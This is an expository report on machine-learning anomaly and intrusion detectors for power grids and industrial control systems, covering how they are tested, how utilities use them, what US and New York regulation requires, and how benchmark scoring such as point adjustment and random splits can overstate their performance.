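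Like other detectors, a density model can flag rare but harmless events such as the planned inspection or the eclipse. The density it assigns to an event also depends on how one chooses to describe the data, even if the model's estimate is perfect, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*.

Suppose the current in a wire is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10 amperes. Readings of 1 and 9 amperes then have the same probability density, so neither is more anomalous. The heat the wire gives off is proportional to the square of the current, and squaring spreads high values further apart. If an engineer records heat instead, the reading for 9 amperes has one ninth the density of the reading for 1 ampere. A detector that flags low-density readings could therefore flag the wire at 9 amperes if it uses heat but not if it uses current.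 An engineer who uses such a detector needs a reason to think that low density in the chosen measurements corresponds to trouble.

### Invariants

An invariant is a relation between readings that should always hold, such as power into a junction equalling power out. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on industrial intrusion detection, gives the example of a water tank whose level must be below the maximum whenever the inlet valve is open. An open valve on a full tank breaks this rule and raises an alarm. Engineers can write such rules from the design of the plant, or a program can search past data for relations that were never broken.

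Writing them by hand is slow. Wolsing and colleagues mention that experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board worked for months on a model of SWaT, a water treatment testbed, without completing one. Their own program, GeCo, tries out simple equations on past data and keeps the one that best predicts each sensor. For the level of one tank in SWaT, it found:

next level = present level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

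An engineer can check this equation against the plant. Inflow raises the water level, outflow lowers it by nearly the same factor, and the last term is a small correction. When the detector raises an alarm, it also identifies the sensor whose equation failed.

GeCo adds up errors over time instead of testing each one separately. At every step it adds the latest error to a running total and subtracts an allowance for ordinary noise, never letting the total fall below zero. Suppose the allowance is 0.5 mm and a faulty level sensor's reading rises by 1 mm every second. No single error stands out, but the total grows by 0.5 mm a second and passes a threshold of 10 mm after 21 seconds. GeCo caught a false rise of 1 mm a second in the SWaT data. But errors smaller than the allowance never accumulate, so the method would not detect an instrument that drifts over weeks.

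GeCo detected 86% of the 36 attacks in the SWaT data, with four false alarms. Expert-written rules detected 53%, with three false alarms. An older program that also searches for invariants matched GeCo's 86%, but with 182 false alarms. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit in which invariants of that kind flagged only 13 to 16 of the same 36 attacks (36–44%). Differences in how the researchers built the rules and counted detections may explain part of the gap. Some of the older program's detections could also have been coincidences, given how many false alarms it raised.

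Sensors limit what this approach can detect. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* notes that invariants miss an intrusion at a stage without meters, or one that stays within normal noise. Some rules found by searching data also reflect operating habits rather than physics. If two pumps never ran together during the training period, the program may record that as an invariant, and the detector will then raise a false alarm the first time operators need both pumps.

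### Message timing and content

Detectors can also monitor the messages that devices exchange. *IPAL* (2021), a paper on industrial intrusion detection, explains that automated equipment communicates more predictably than office computers do, which makes its normal traffic easier to model. Some models use only the volume of traffic. They can detect a flood of messages, but a single forged message barely changes the volume, so a detector has to examine message contents to find it.

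*Anomaly Detection in Digital Substation Communication Using Transformer-Based Distribution Fitting* (Goyel, Presekal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector, built at TU Delft. The detector reads GOOSE messages, which devices in a digital substation send each other to report events such as a breaker opening. Each message carries data and two counters. One counter goes up when the data change, while the other goes up with each repeat and returns to zero after a change. Messages also arrive faster for a while after an event, so timing, counters and content normally change together.

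The detector is a reconstruction model trained only on normal messages. It takes a window of 30 consecutive messages and reconstructs their arrival rate, counter changes and data values. For each feature, the researchers chose the best fit to the errors on normal messages from 34 types of statistical curve. The bell curve fitted worst in the examples they plotted, so the usual three-standard-deviation rule would have put the thresholds in the wrong place. They set each threshold so that about 0.135% of normal errors exceed it. The detector raises an alarm when the error on any feature exceeds its threshold. If errors on the 11 features are independent, about 1.5% of normal windows raise a false alarm.

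Goyel and colleagues tested the detector on two public datasets. One is a simulation of a substation with 18 devices, and the other, PowerDuck, contains recordings from a smaller number of real devices. Neither comes from a working substation. They trained the detector on about half of the normal messages and tested it on 30% of the normal messages and the attacks. They left out floods of messages. They repeated the training at least ten times and averaged the results.

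| Dataset | Source | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerDuck | Real devices in a test setup | 96.8% | 0.77 |
| Synthesized dataset | Simulated substation | 95.7% | 0.50 |

PR-AUC summarises precision across all levels of recall, so unlike ROC-AUC it falls when false alarms outnumber real anomalies. Attacks made up less than 5% of the data. A ROC-AUC near 96% with a PR-AUC of 0.50 means the detector ranks most attacks above most normal traffic, but many of its alarms are false. The researchers attribute the lower PR-AUC to the windows. One bad message stays in the window for 30 steps, so the detector flags 30 windows in a row without identifying the message responsible.

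The detector did better than the four published methods that the researchers rebuilt for comparison. On PowerDuck, most of the models caught replayed messages, false breaker trips and fake measurements, but most failed on suppression attacks, which cause a device to discard genuine messages. The new detector did better on these attacks, and the researchers credit its use of timing and counters as well as content. It takes about 3.5 milliseconds per message on an ordinary workstation, but they have not tested it on live traffic yet.

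A model of messages can only test whether a message fits the usual pattern. *IPAL* warns of attacks in which every message is legitimate but arrives at the wrong moment for the physical process. An order to open a breaker may have the right format, counters and timing but still overload a neighbouring line that is already close to its limit. To detect the danger, a detector would also need the grid's power flows, which GOOSE messages about the breaker may not contain.

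## What grid operators use today

The detectors described so far mostly ran on simulations, testbeds or stored recordings. In daily grid operations, learned models more often forecast demand or help decide which equipment to maintain first. Tools that help operators sort alarms are being tested, and learned detectors for PMU data exist mainly in research papers. US rules will require many utilities to look for anomalies inside their control networks, but a utility can comply without machine learning.

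### What the surveys show

NERC's November 2024 survey about uses of AI drew 47 responses. On a scale from 0 to 5, cybersecurity uses averaged 2.12 and phasor measurement unit (PMU) monitoring averaged 1.60.

With so few responses, these averages are only rough. PMU monitoring would average 1.60 if 15 respondents gave it a 5 and the other 32 gave it a 0, making about a third of respondents heavy users. It could also average 1.60 with no heavy users, if nearly everyone answered 1 or 2. The gap between the two uses is uncertain too. If individual answers typically varied by 1.5 points, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way.

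NERC also found that some products sold as AI were simpler statistics. One simple statistic is the Z-score, the number of standard deviations between a reading and its past average. If a transformer's temperature averages 60 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, a reading of 75 °C has a Z-score of 3. Such a product may still be good value, since anyone can check the calculation. But the average and standard deviation come from past data, so a Z-score can also fail when conditions change. For example, a transformer that starts serving a new factory may run at 75 °C every day without being faulty.

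CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, ran a larger survey between late 2022 and early 2023. It had 109 participants, 58 of them system operators, but it predates most of the language-model tools now on trial. In autumn 2025, Tuohy (2025) described the field as having good ideas but a "generally low level of maturity and adoption" in *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning*, a presentation for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities.

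Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) sorts possible uses of AI by how ready the technique is (ready now, emerging or future) and by how much harm it could do (four levels of consequence). These are separate questions because the same forecasting model might help plan next month's maintenance or drive an alarm that operators have minutes to act on, and success in the first job is weak evidence that the model would succeed in the second.

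### Forecasts and market data in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes in unusual detail what it was using, developing and considering that August.

| Task | Status in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Forecasting battery charge and the demand of large flexible loads | Learned models in use |
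| Finding the errors behind abnormal market prices | Hand-written rules in use, learned tool in development |
| Flagging telemetry that does not match its source's usual behaviour | Possible future use |
| Tracing power oscillations to their origin | Possible future use |

The forecasting tools update every hour and predict up to a week ahead. Their main forecast averages the results of seven kinds of model, including random forests and boosted trees, and an LSTM provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Forecasting detectors use the same kinds of model, but they also raise an alarm when the forecast error crosses a threshold. The forecasting tools have no such alarm, so a poor forecast may mislead a planner but cannot cause a missed alarm.

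The market tool is closer to an anomaly detector. Every few minutes, a program calculates how much each plant should generate, and real-time prices follow from its results. Suppose a data error makes a cheap 200 MW plant appear unavailable. The program uses a more expensive plant instead, and the price jumps from $30 to $90 per megawatt-hour. A price of $90 is ordinary on a hot afternoon, so a limit on price alone would not reveal the error. The detector also has to check the program's input data.

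ERCOT found that most abnormal prices came from erroneous input data. Staff were using a rule-based model to find these errors, but it was slow and error-prone, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. The replacement combines Z-scores and another standard statistical test with learned models, including boosted trees and an LSTM. ERCOT reports faster diagnosis in early results.

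ERCOT also lists market anomaly detection among the machine-learning techniques it has "already deployed", but according to its detailed description, the learned tool is still in development.

Several obstacles have slowed adoption. ERCOT describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access, and few of its staff have training in machine learning. Security standards limit its use of cloud computing. Models also need continuous tuning because the grid keeps changing, and power engineers hesitate to trust a recommendation they can't trace. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) also reports that the people developing these tools are dispersed, and proposes that grid operators bring their work together.

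### Equipment health

Utilities have adopted machine learning more for equipment maintenance than for control-room operations. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists maintenance prioritisation among the main current uses, alongside demand forecasting. Learned models suit this task because a transformer often deteriorates over months. A false alarm therefore leads to an unnecessary inspection rather than a hurried decision, and routine inspections may still catch what the model misses.

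Engineers already have good rules for some of this work. For example, overheating and electrical arcing break down the oil inside a transformer, and each produces a characteristic mix of gases. EPRI's *Transmission Asset Management Analytics (P34)* describes a test of learned models against the institute's rule-based transformer software. A hybrid of the two performed best and improved failure prediction. This makes sense if the rules cover known kinds of damage and the models detect combinations of signs that nobody has written a rule for. The hybrid could still rate a transformer as healthy if it is failing in a way that is new to both.

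Other tools look for signs of damage in the shape of the electrical wave. T&D World (2025), a trade magazine, features AWARE (Advanced Waveform Anomaly Recognition), from the utility Southern California Edison. Traditional fault locators report a fault only after it has occurred, while tools like AWARE look for slight distortions in the wave that may come before it. For instance, a cracked insulator can leak brief pulses of current long before it fails completely. A PMU might not show such a pulse because it reduces the wave to a size and a phase. The magazine describes these tools as "moving closer to pre-fault detection", which is not a measured detection rate.

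Some useful warnings come from data other than electrical measurements. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data for managing vegetation near its lines, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Drone images might have shown the overgrown trees that caused FirstEnergy's line failures in 2003. For faults like these, adding a new source of data may help more than improving a model of the electrical measurements.

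### PMU monitoring

Control rooms such as Bonneville's already display PMU data. A program can detect oscillations in that data without machine learning by measuring their size directly and comparing it with a limit.

Finding where an oscillation started is harder, because it spreads through the grid along many paths and may be larger far from its source than close to it. ERCOT suggests that a model could learn how these signals travel from features such as their size, direction and phase. It calls its assessment preliminary and says a more thorough study must come before any implementation.

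Dai and Chen's modest scores on real PMU data also suggest that the technology is immature. An operator who wanted to catch most events with their model would probably get many false alarms.

General-purpose language models are also being tried for fault diagnosis. EPRI (2026) showed a prototype in which ChatGPT diagnosed a short circuit on a single phase from a screenshot of the waveform. The prototype is part of an assistant for engineers who run simulations. They can check its answer against the fault they simulated, whereas control room operators have no known fault to check against.

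### Alarm triage

A single fault on a line can set off many alarms. The line's breaker opens, voltages fall at nearby substations, and neighbouring lines pick up the lost flow and exceed their limits. Triage means deciding which alarms to deal with first.

EPRI's aLLarMa tool applies a language model to this problem. An operator asks in plain English for information such as all voltage alarms at a substation, and the tool returns a table of matching alarms, a diagram of the related equipment and a written explanation. It can also find chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly and make more important ones harder to notice. Utilities can run it on their own computers without an internet connection.

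The tool is still being trialled. EPRI offers a public demonstration site and labels screens from the online version "early stage". According to EPRI's March 2026 presentation, the tool had recently begun to suggest basic actions to operators.

EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model to prevent false answers, and says the tool's guardrails "eliminate hallucinations". The separation should stop the model from inventing a voltage reading, but it may not prevent every error, because the model still has to interpret the question. If an operator asks about alarms "near" a substation and the tool searches only that substation, the table could contain only correct rows and still omit the most important alarm.

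Triage can also hide an alarm that a detector has correctly raised. If a tool ranks the alarm fortieth and the operator reads only the first ten, the effect is the same as missing the event. Triage tools can also only sort alarms that have been raised. A tool that searched FirstEnergy's alarms during the 2003 blackout would have found none for the lines that had tripped.

NREL, a US national energy laboratory, has developed the concept of eGridGPT, a language model to help control-room operators make decisions. As with aLLarMa, a separate program still has to detect the fault.

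### What the rules require inside control networks

CIP-015-1, the US standard for monitoring inside control networks, does not require machine learning. According to NERC, FERC directed it to write "forward-looking, objective-based" requirements, so the standard sets a goal and lets each utility choose the method.

The standard applies to all high-impact systems, meaning those whose failure or misuse could do the most harm to the grid, and to medium-impact systems with an outside network connection (FERC, 2025). It does not cover low-impact systems or isolated medium-impact ones, although an intruder could still reach an isolated system through an infected laptop or memory stick.

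The stated purpose of NERC's standard CIP-015-1 is to "improve the probability of detecting anomalous or unauthorized network activity". The standard sets no minimum for that probability and no limit on false alarms, so a utility that detects nine in ten intrusions and one that detects three in ten could both comply.

NERC is keeping the same approach as it extends the standard. Its draft *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (December 2025) again asks each utility for "one or more documented process(es)" for monitoring. The existing version takes effect on October 1, 2028, according to Brooks in *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved*, a page from the security company Dragos. Utilities that monitor their internal traffic today are therefore doing so before they have to, and the rule's approval is little evidence of how many have started.

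The record-keeping rules affect whether anyone will be able to count the events that detectors miss. MRO's *Reliability Standard CIP-015-1 and the Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM) Journey*, guidance from a regional reliability body, explains that utilities must keep data on activity they judge anomalous until they finish evaluating it. They must also protect the data they collect from unauthorised deletion or changes.

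Suppose an intruder copies files in March without raising an alarm, and the utility learns of it in September. This rule did not require the utility to keep the March traffic, because nobody had judged it anomalous. If the traffic is gone, the utility cannot find out why its detector missed the intrusion or test whether a lower threshold would have caught it.

### New York's order to list every use

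On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how electric, gas and water utilities use AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that regulators saw new risks to critical infrastructure. According to Utility Dive's fuller account, the order gave each utility 60 days, until November 16, to file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose its policies and procedures for them. The commission will compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI.

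After that, utilities must report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). They must also state what kind of model each use involves, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. This matters for anomaly detection because a detector that monitors a power transformer fails in very different ways from a language model that answers customers' questions, and a count of "AI systems" would combine them.

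The commission defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. This certainly includes a learned detector, and it might also include a fixed voltage limit, since an alarm is in effect a recommendation to look at something. One utility may list its simple statistical tools while another leaves them out, so readers will need the descriptions as well as the totals to compare utilities.

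Statements from September, before the filing deadline, mention few uses of AI that could be anomaly detection. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to "proactively identify potential equipment issues". That could mean a detector that runs continuously on sensor data, or software that examines inspection photographs once a year. The other examples included outage prediction, forecasts of electricity use and a system that helps National Grid find connection capacity for large customers.

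The regulators were concerned about risks including "functional brittleness", the tendency of a system to work in familiar conditions and fail in others. An inventory can show where a utility has installed a detector that might be brittle, but finding out whether it is brittle requires test results or a record of the anomalies it missed.

### Miss rates in service

Published accounts rarely give the facts needed to judge a learned detector in service, such as its training data, its threshold and how often engineers retrain it. The most serious gap is that the public record contains no miss rates measured during grid operation, only test scores from research datasets and general reports of benefits.

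Part of the reason is that misses are much harder to count than false alarms. A utility can check each alarm and record whether it was real. To count misses, it needs separate evidence of every fault, such as repair records, relay trips or calls from customers. These sources reveal a failed transformer, but they may never reveal a meter that reads slightly high or an intruder who copied files and left. A miss rate based on known faults can therefore be lower than the true rate.

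Real faults are also rare, so even a perfect record is weak evidence at first. If a detector has a recall of r and misses are independent, the chance that it catches all of n faults is rⁿ. A detector with a recall of only 74% has about a 5% chance of catching ten faults in a row, so ten catches out of ten are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with missing about a quarter of all faults. Showing at the same level that the miss rate is below 5% would take 59 faults without a miss. At five known faults a year, that would take almost 12 years, during which the grid would change and engineers would probably retrain the model several times.

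Pooling records from many utilities would shorten the wait if they used similar detectors and kept comparable records. But the records may not exist. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not trace what information an AI system had used, or how and why it had acted. ERCOT has admitted that pricing errors could go unnoticed for over six months. Public statements about errors missed in operation are rare, and this one concerns the hand-written rules that the learned tool is meant to replace.

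## What test scores show about attacks and faults not seen in training

Utilities don't publish how often their detectors miss attacks or faults in service, so most of what outsiders know about machine-learning detectors comes from test scores. Many of these scores look excellent, and *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) cites detection rates above 99% for industrial intrusion detectors. But researchers often test a detector on the same types of attack it was trained on, and one popular scoring rule gives even random guessing a high score. A detector with an excellent score can therefore miss nearly every attack of a new type.

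### The test data

Attacking a working plant to collect data would endanger it, so researchers stage attacks on testbeds. Three public datasets have become the standard benchmarks for detectors that read physical measurements. SWaT comes from the water treatment testbed where researchers tested GeCo, and WADI comes from a connected water distribution testbed. HAI comes from a testbed that combines a boiler, a turbine and water tanks with a simulated power grid. The table lists the versions used in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at RWTH Aachen University.

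| Dataset | Process | Measured values | Test records | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment | 51 | 449,919 | 36 |
| WADI | Water distribution | 127 | 172,801 | 14 |
| HAI | Boiler, turbine, water tanks, simulated grid | 79 | 402,005 | 50 |

Each record covers one second. All three datasets include separate training data without attacks, which suits one-class detectors. Only HAI has a connection with electricity, and its grid is simulated. The labelled anomalies are all staged attacks, so the datasets do not directly test natural faults, although a frozen reading looks much the same whether an attack or a fault caused it. The SWaT team ran each attack only once, so a detector's result on any one attack is based on a single example.

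Papers that name the same dataset may have used different data. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes a version of HAI with 86 measured values and 284,400 test records. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), which compares five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, does not treat differences between results as real effects when the test data were not matched.

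Many results are hard to compare. Wolsing surveyed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detectors and found that 509 used a single dataset and only a third used a public dataset. On average, a paper compared its detector with 0.5 earlier detectors.

### Random splits

A supervised detector needs attacks in both its training data and its test data. Researchers usually shuffle all the records, train on 80% of them and test on the other 20%.

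Suppose a dataset contains ten examples of one type of attack, and a random 20% of the data is set aside for testing. The chance that all ten land in the test set is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The detector will almost certainly have trained on every type of attack in the test set, so a high score shows only that it recognises more examples of familiar attacks. Kus and colleagues accept this kind of test for image classification, where the pictures a model classifies in use resemble its training pictures, but reject it for security because attackers keep changing their methods.

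Shuffling also puts neighbouring seconds of the same attack in both the training and test data. The test by Gillioz and colleagues has the same weakness with neighbouring hours.

### Full credit for one detected point

An attack can last for hours and cover thousands of records. According to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), Xu and colleagues introduced a scoring rule for such cases in 2018, called point adjustment. If a detector flags any record during an attack, the rule counts every record of that attack as detected. The reasoning is that one alarm may be enough for operators to respond in time. But false alarms still count one record at a time, so one lucky guess during a long attack can outweigh many false alarms in the score.

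Take a test of 10,000 seconds that includes one attack lasting 1,000 seconds. A random detector ignores the data and flags 1% of all seconds, which gives about 10 during the attack and 90 outside it. Its ordinary F1 is:

2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 90 + 990) = 0.02

Point adjustment raises the 10 detected seconds to 1,000 and cuts the 990 missed seconds to zero:

2 × 1,000 / (2 × 1,000 + 90 + 0) = 0.96

The table compares it with a useful detector that flags 600 seconds of the attack and 200 normal seconds.

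| Scoring rule | Random detector | Useful detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F1 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Point-adjusted F1, if the detector flags at least 20% of the attack | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Composite F1 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

In 2022, Kim and colleagues tested random anomaly scores on real benchmarks. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), the random scores achieved the highest F1 with point adjustment on most of the datasets, ahead of leading published methods, and the lowest F1 without it.

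The last two rows of the table show proposed fixes to the scoring. The first, explained in *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023), gives credit for a whole attack only if the detector flags at least a set percentage of it. The second, a composite score, combines the share of attacks detected with ordinary precision, so one lucky guess during an attack counts as only one correct alarm. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends this score when one warning per attack is enough.

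Point adjustment is still in use. *DARTs* (2025) presents a new detector and uses point adjustment for all its results on SWaT and WADI. Readers can't tell from a point-adjusted score alone whether the detector beats random guessing.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, checked whether random detectors could also do well under the newer rules. Lyu used six other benchmarks and called a rule "gameable" if a random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at least a quarter of the data series. With a single random attempt, none of the rules was gameable. When Lyu kept the best of several attempts, one newer kind of F1 became gameable after three attempts, and scores based on the ROC curve after about nine to eleven. Scores based on precision and recall barely changed on most of the benchmarks, and scores under the percentage rule barely changed either. Readers therefore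 need to know how many runs were made to get a published score, especially a ROC-AUC.

Ordinary scoring is also biased, because long attacks dominate it. One of the 36 attacks in SWaT accounts for 63% of the attack records, so a detector that caught only that attack would have a recall of 63%. Wolsing found that Seq2SeqNN, a neural-network detector, caught 27 of the attacks but had a low recall because it missed the long one. Counting each attack once, whatever its length, and reporting false alarms separately avoids this bias.

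### Withholding attacks from training

Kus and colleagues tested supervised detectors on attacks they had removed from the training data. They used a public dataset from a miniature gas pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. It contains 274,628 network packets, about 22% of them from attacks. The 35 types of attack fall into seven categories, including false pressure readings, changes to control settings, commands that switch equipment, and scans of the network.

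Kus and colleagues chose three published detectors: a random forest, a support vector machine and a form of LSTM. All three had public code and results that other researchers had already reproduced. The team also wrote to the researchers behind four other papers but received only one reply, from a laboratory that the main author had left. Kus and colleagues tried to rebuild the detectors from those papers themselves but could not reproduce the published scores.

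The test worked as follows:

1. Divide the dataset into five equal parts, and set one aside for testing.
2. Remove every packet of one attack category from the other four parts, and add those packets to the test data.
3. Train the detector on what remains, and measure its recall on the withheld category.
4. Repeat this with each of the five parts as the test part, and average the results.

The researchers withheld each of the seven categories from training in turn, and then each of the 35 types. The random forest's recall on changes to control settings fell from 97.8% to 2.2%, and the LSTM's recall on commands that switch equipment fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. But when the withheld category was attacks that use unusual function codes, the random forest still caught 100% of them and the LSTM 99.9%.

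A function code is a number in each message that specifies which operation the receiving device should carry out. Normal traffic on the pipeline uses only some of the possible codes. The withheld attacks used other codes, and so did some of the network scans, which were still in the training data. The two detectors had evidently learned from the scans to flag messages with these codes.

A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained each detector on only one attack category and tested it on the others. The random forest and the LSTM had high recall on both the scans and the unusual function codes after training on either one, in some cases 100%. The support vector machine caught only 54.1% of the function-code attacks when they were missing from its training data.

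Attacks that changed control settings had no counterpart in the other categories. Within the category, several pairs of attacks altered the same setting in different ways, and a detector trained on one attack in a pair could often recognise the other. Leaving a single type out of training therefore did little harm in most cases, but recall fell sharply when the whole category was left out, because the detector had then seen neither attack in any pair.

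The false pressure readings show how narrow this learning could be. The dataset's documentation describes three of the attack types identically, as random values. Two of them produced readings far outside the pipeline's normal range, and all three detectors still caught these when the researchers left them out of training. The third type stayed mostly within the normal range, and when it was left out, recall on it dropped sharply for all three detectors. Training on the third type helped the random forest catch the extreme readings, but training on the extreme readings did not help it catch the third type. Attacks grouped by purpose may therefore have nothing in common that a detector can use.

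Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors had mostly learned signatures of known attacks rather than the pipeline's normal behaviour. Choosing a detector by the usual test would also have meant picking the wrong one for some new attacks. The support vector machine was less accurate than the random forest on familiar attacks, but its recall was 8 to 20 percentage points higher than that of the other two detectors on the three attack categories where detection fell most when they were withheld from training. It did worse than both on the other four categories.

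Precision hardly changed when attacks were absent from the training data, rising slightly for two of the detectors and falling by at most 1.6 percentage points for the LSTM. A utility that checked only whether its alarms were genuine would therefore not notice that the detector was missing a whole category of attack.

The 2.2% is the share of attack packets flagged, not the share of attacks detected, so an attack that sends many packets has more chances of being flagged. If an attack sent 100 packets among 100,000 normal ones, a detector with a recall of 2.2% would flag about two of the attack packets. The random forest in this study also flagged about 0.2% of normal packets by mistake, which would add about 200 false alarms. An analyst would have little chance of picking out the real alarms among them.

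The study covers one small pipeline and three detectors, so its exact figures may not hold for a substation. Wolsing later found further evidence of memorisation in two of the three detectors by varying the number of attack packets in the same dataset's training data. The full training set has about 48,000 attack packets. With 5,000, the random forest's recall fell from 98.7% to about 44%, although every type of attack was still in the test. The random forest needed only three examples to learn one attack with an unused function code, but its recall on another, which altered sensor readings, kept rising almost in proportion to the number of examples. A detector that had learned how the pipeline normally behaves should not need tens of thousands of attack packets, and no utility could safely collect that many on its own equipment.

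### Detectors that train only on normal data

Unlike these supervised detectors, a one-class detector is trained without examples of attacks, so every attack in a test is new to it. Wolsing ran nine one-class detectors on SWaT, WADI, HAI and a fourth dataset. The table gives the results for six of them. None of the other three caught more attacks than GeCo on any of these datasets.

| Detector | SWaT: caught of 36 (false alarms) | WADI: caught of 14 (false alarms) | HAI: caught of 50 (false alarms) |
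|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo, learned equations | 31 (4) | 11 (0) | 45 (8) |
| Invariant, rules found by searching past data | 31 (185) | 6 (2) | 25 (14) |
| Seq2SeqNN, neural network forecasts | 27 (36) | 9 (7) | 13 (14) |
| MinMax, a range check | 24 (7) | 8 (3) | 43 (3) |
| PASAD, departures from usual signal patterns | 16 (14) | 5 (3) | 8 (51) |
| Histogram, how often each value occurs | 13 (0) | 7 (6) | 14 (0) |

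The reply is partly right. GeCo caught most of the attacks in all three datasets with few false alarms, without training on any. But these figures are not directly comparable with those of Kus and colleagues, because here an attack counts as caught if a single alarm overlaps with it. GeCo is also Wolsing's own design, as are the range check, the histogram and two of the detectors not shown.

Most of the other detectors did much worse, and a detector's results on one dataset poorly predicted its results on the next. Seq2SeqNN caught 75% of the attacks in SWaT but only 26% in HAI. The invariant program caught as many attacks as GeCo in SWaT but fewer than half of those in WADI. Three attacks in SWaT and one in WADI escaped all nine detectors. An operator who ran all nine on SWaT and responded to any alarm would have caught 33 attacks but also received 152 false alarms.

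Counting false alarms makes some of them look more serious than they are. The range check often raised its alarm slightly late or while the plant was still recovering from an attack, and an operator would probably have connected those alarms with the attack. Extending each of the range check's alarms by one minute cut its false alarms on SWaT from seven to two. The invariant program's false alarms were scattered through normal operation, so an operator would have had no attack to connect them with.

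The range check records the lowest and highest value of each sensor during training and widens that range by half its width on each side. If a tank's level ranged from 500 to 800 mm in training, the alarm limits are 350 and 950 mm. This rule caught two thirds of the attacks in SWaT and 86% of those in HAI. Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, found that such simple detectors could match complex published ones, because many benchmark attacks push a value far out of range, freeze it, or change it unusually fast.

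An attack can thus be new to a detector and still easy to detect. Contextual anomalies such as the hydro plant's false zero are harder to detect, so high recall on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a detector will catch new anomalies that look ordinary.

The detectors trained only on normal operation, but their designers already knew what kinds of departure from it to look for. Wolsing and colleagues based their simple rules partly on attack patterns they had seen in the benchmark data.

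Knowledge of the attacks can also influence the choice of a detector's settings. Wolsing trained TABOR, one of the three detectors missing from the table, many times on SWaT with different settings. Its F1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.79, with a median of 0.15. Finding the settings that give 0.79 requires labelled attacks, as does choosing the threshold with the best F1. A utility with only normal data would have to guess, and judging by the median, its guess would usually score poorly.

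### How the result depends on the attack

A single score for a whole dataset hides differences between attacks. In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) measured which kinds of behaviour the attacks in the SWaT, WADI and HAI datasets produce. They cut the recordings into 60-record windows and scored each one for slow drift, sudden spikes, oscillation, repeated patterns and frequent switching of equipment.

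The three datasets test different things. In HAI, attack windows had larger jumps than normal ones. The typical spike score, measured in standard deviations of normal readings, rose from 1.73 to 2.15. In SWaT it fell from 0.22 to 0.03 because readings often froze during attacks, so a detector that looks for sudden jumps would find little there. In WADI, attack windows differed only slightly from normal ones on most measures. Frequent switching was almost absent from all three datasets, so a detector's high score on them is weak evidence of how it would handle an attack that repeatedly opens and closes a valve or breaker.

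Kampourakis and colleagues also trained a random forest, first to separate attacks from normal operation and then to classify the main behaviour in each attack window. Its macro-F1 fell from 85.4% in the first task to 37.8% in the second on SWaT, from 85.2% to 42.9% on WADI, and from 76.7% to 58.0% on HAI.

The researchers warn against reading these drops as newly discovered misses. Naming a behaviour is harder than spotting an attack, and a simple formula assigned the correct answers. If the model labels a drift as a spike, that counts as an error on the second task, even though an operator would still have received an alarm. The mistake could still affect the response, because a spike may call for an immediate shutdown, while a slow drift may need only recalibration over the next few hours.

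In *Poster*, Lenz, Weidmann and Henze (2026) ran four detectors on recordings from another water distribution testbed and compared their actual detection rates for different attack techniques. The scores in the table range from 0 to 1 and are a form of recall designed for events that last for some time. In a denial-of-service attack, the intruder stops equipment from communicating, for instance by flooding it with messages. In a loss of view, operators no longer receive the readings they need.

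| Detector | What it monitors | Whole dataset | Denial of service | Loss of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterArrivalTime | Message timing | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Kitsune | Several features of network traffic | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| One-class support vector machine | Physical process | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| GeCo | Physical process | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

GeCo was best overall, but the timing detector did far better on denial of service. This makes sense, since a flood of messages disturbs their timing at once but may not change the water levels for a while. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would have rejected the timing detector. The comparison is small, covering six technique labels across three attack scenarios, and recall does not count false alarms.

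Lenz and colleagues propose that operators share reports of current attacks and switch to whichever detector has done best against them. This could help when a known technique is spreading from one plant to another, but it would help less against a new technique, which would have no reports or test results. The researchers acknowledge that a detector specialised in one technique may miss others, and suggest running several detectors together and giving more weight to those suited to the current threat.

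### Unseen patterns in household electricity data

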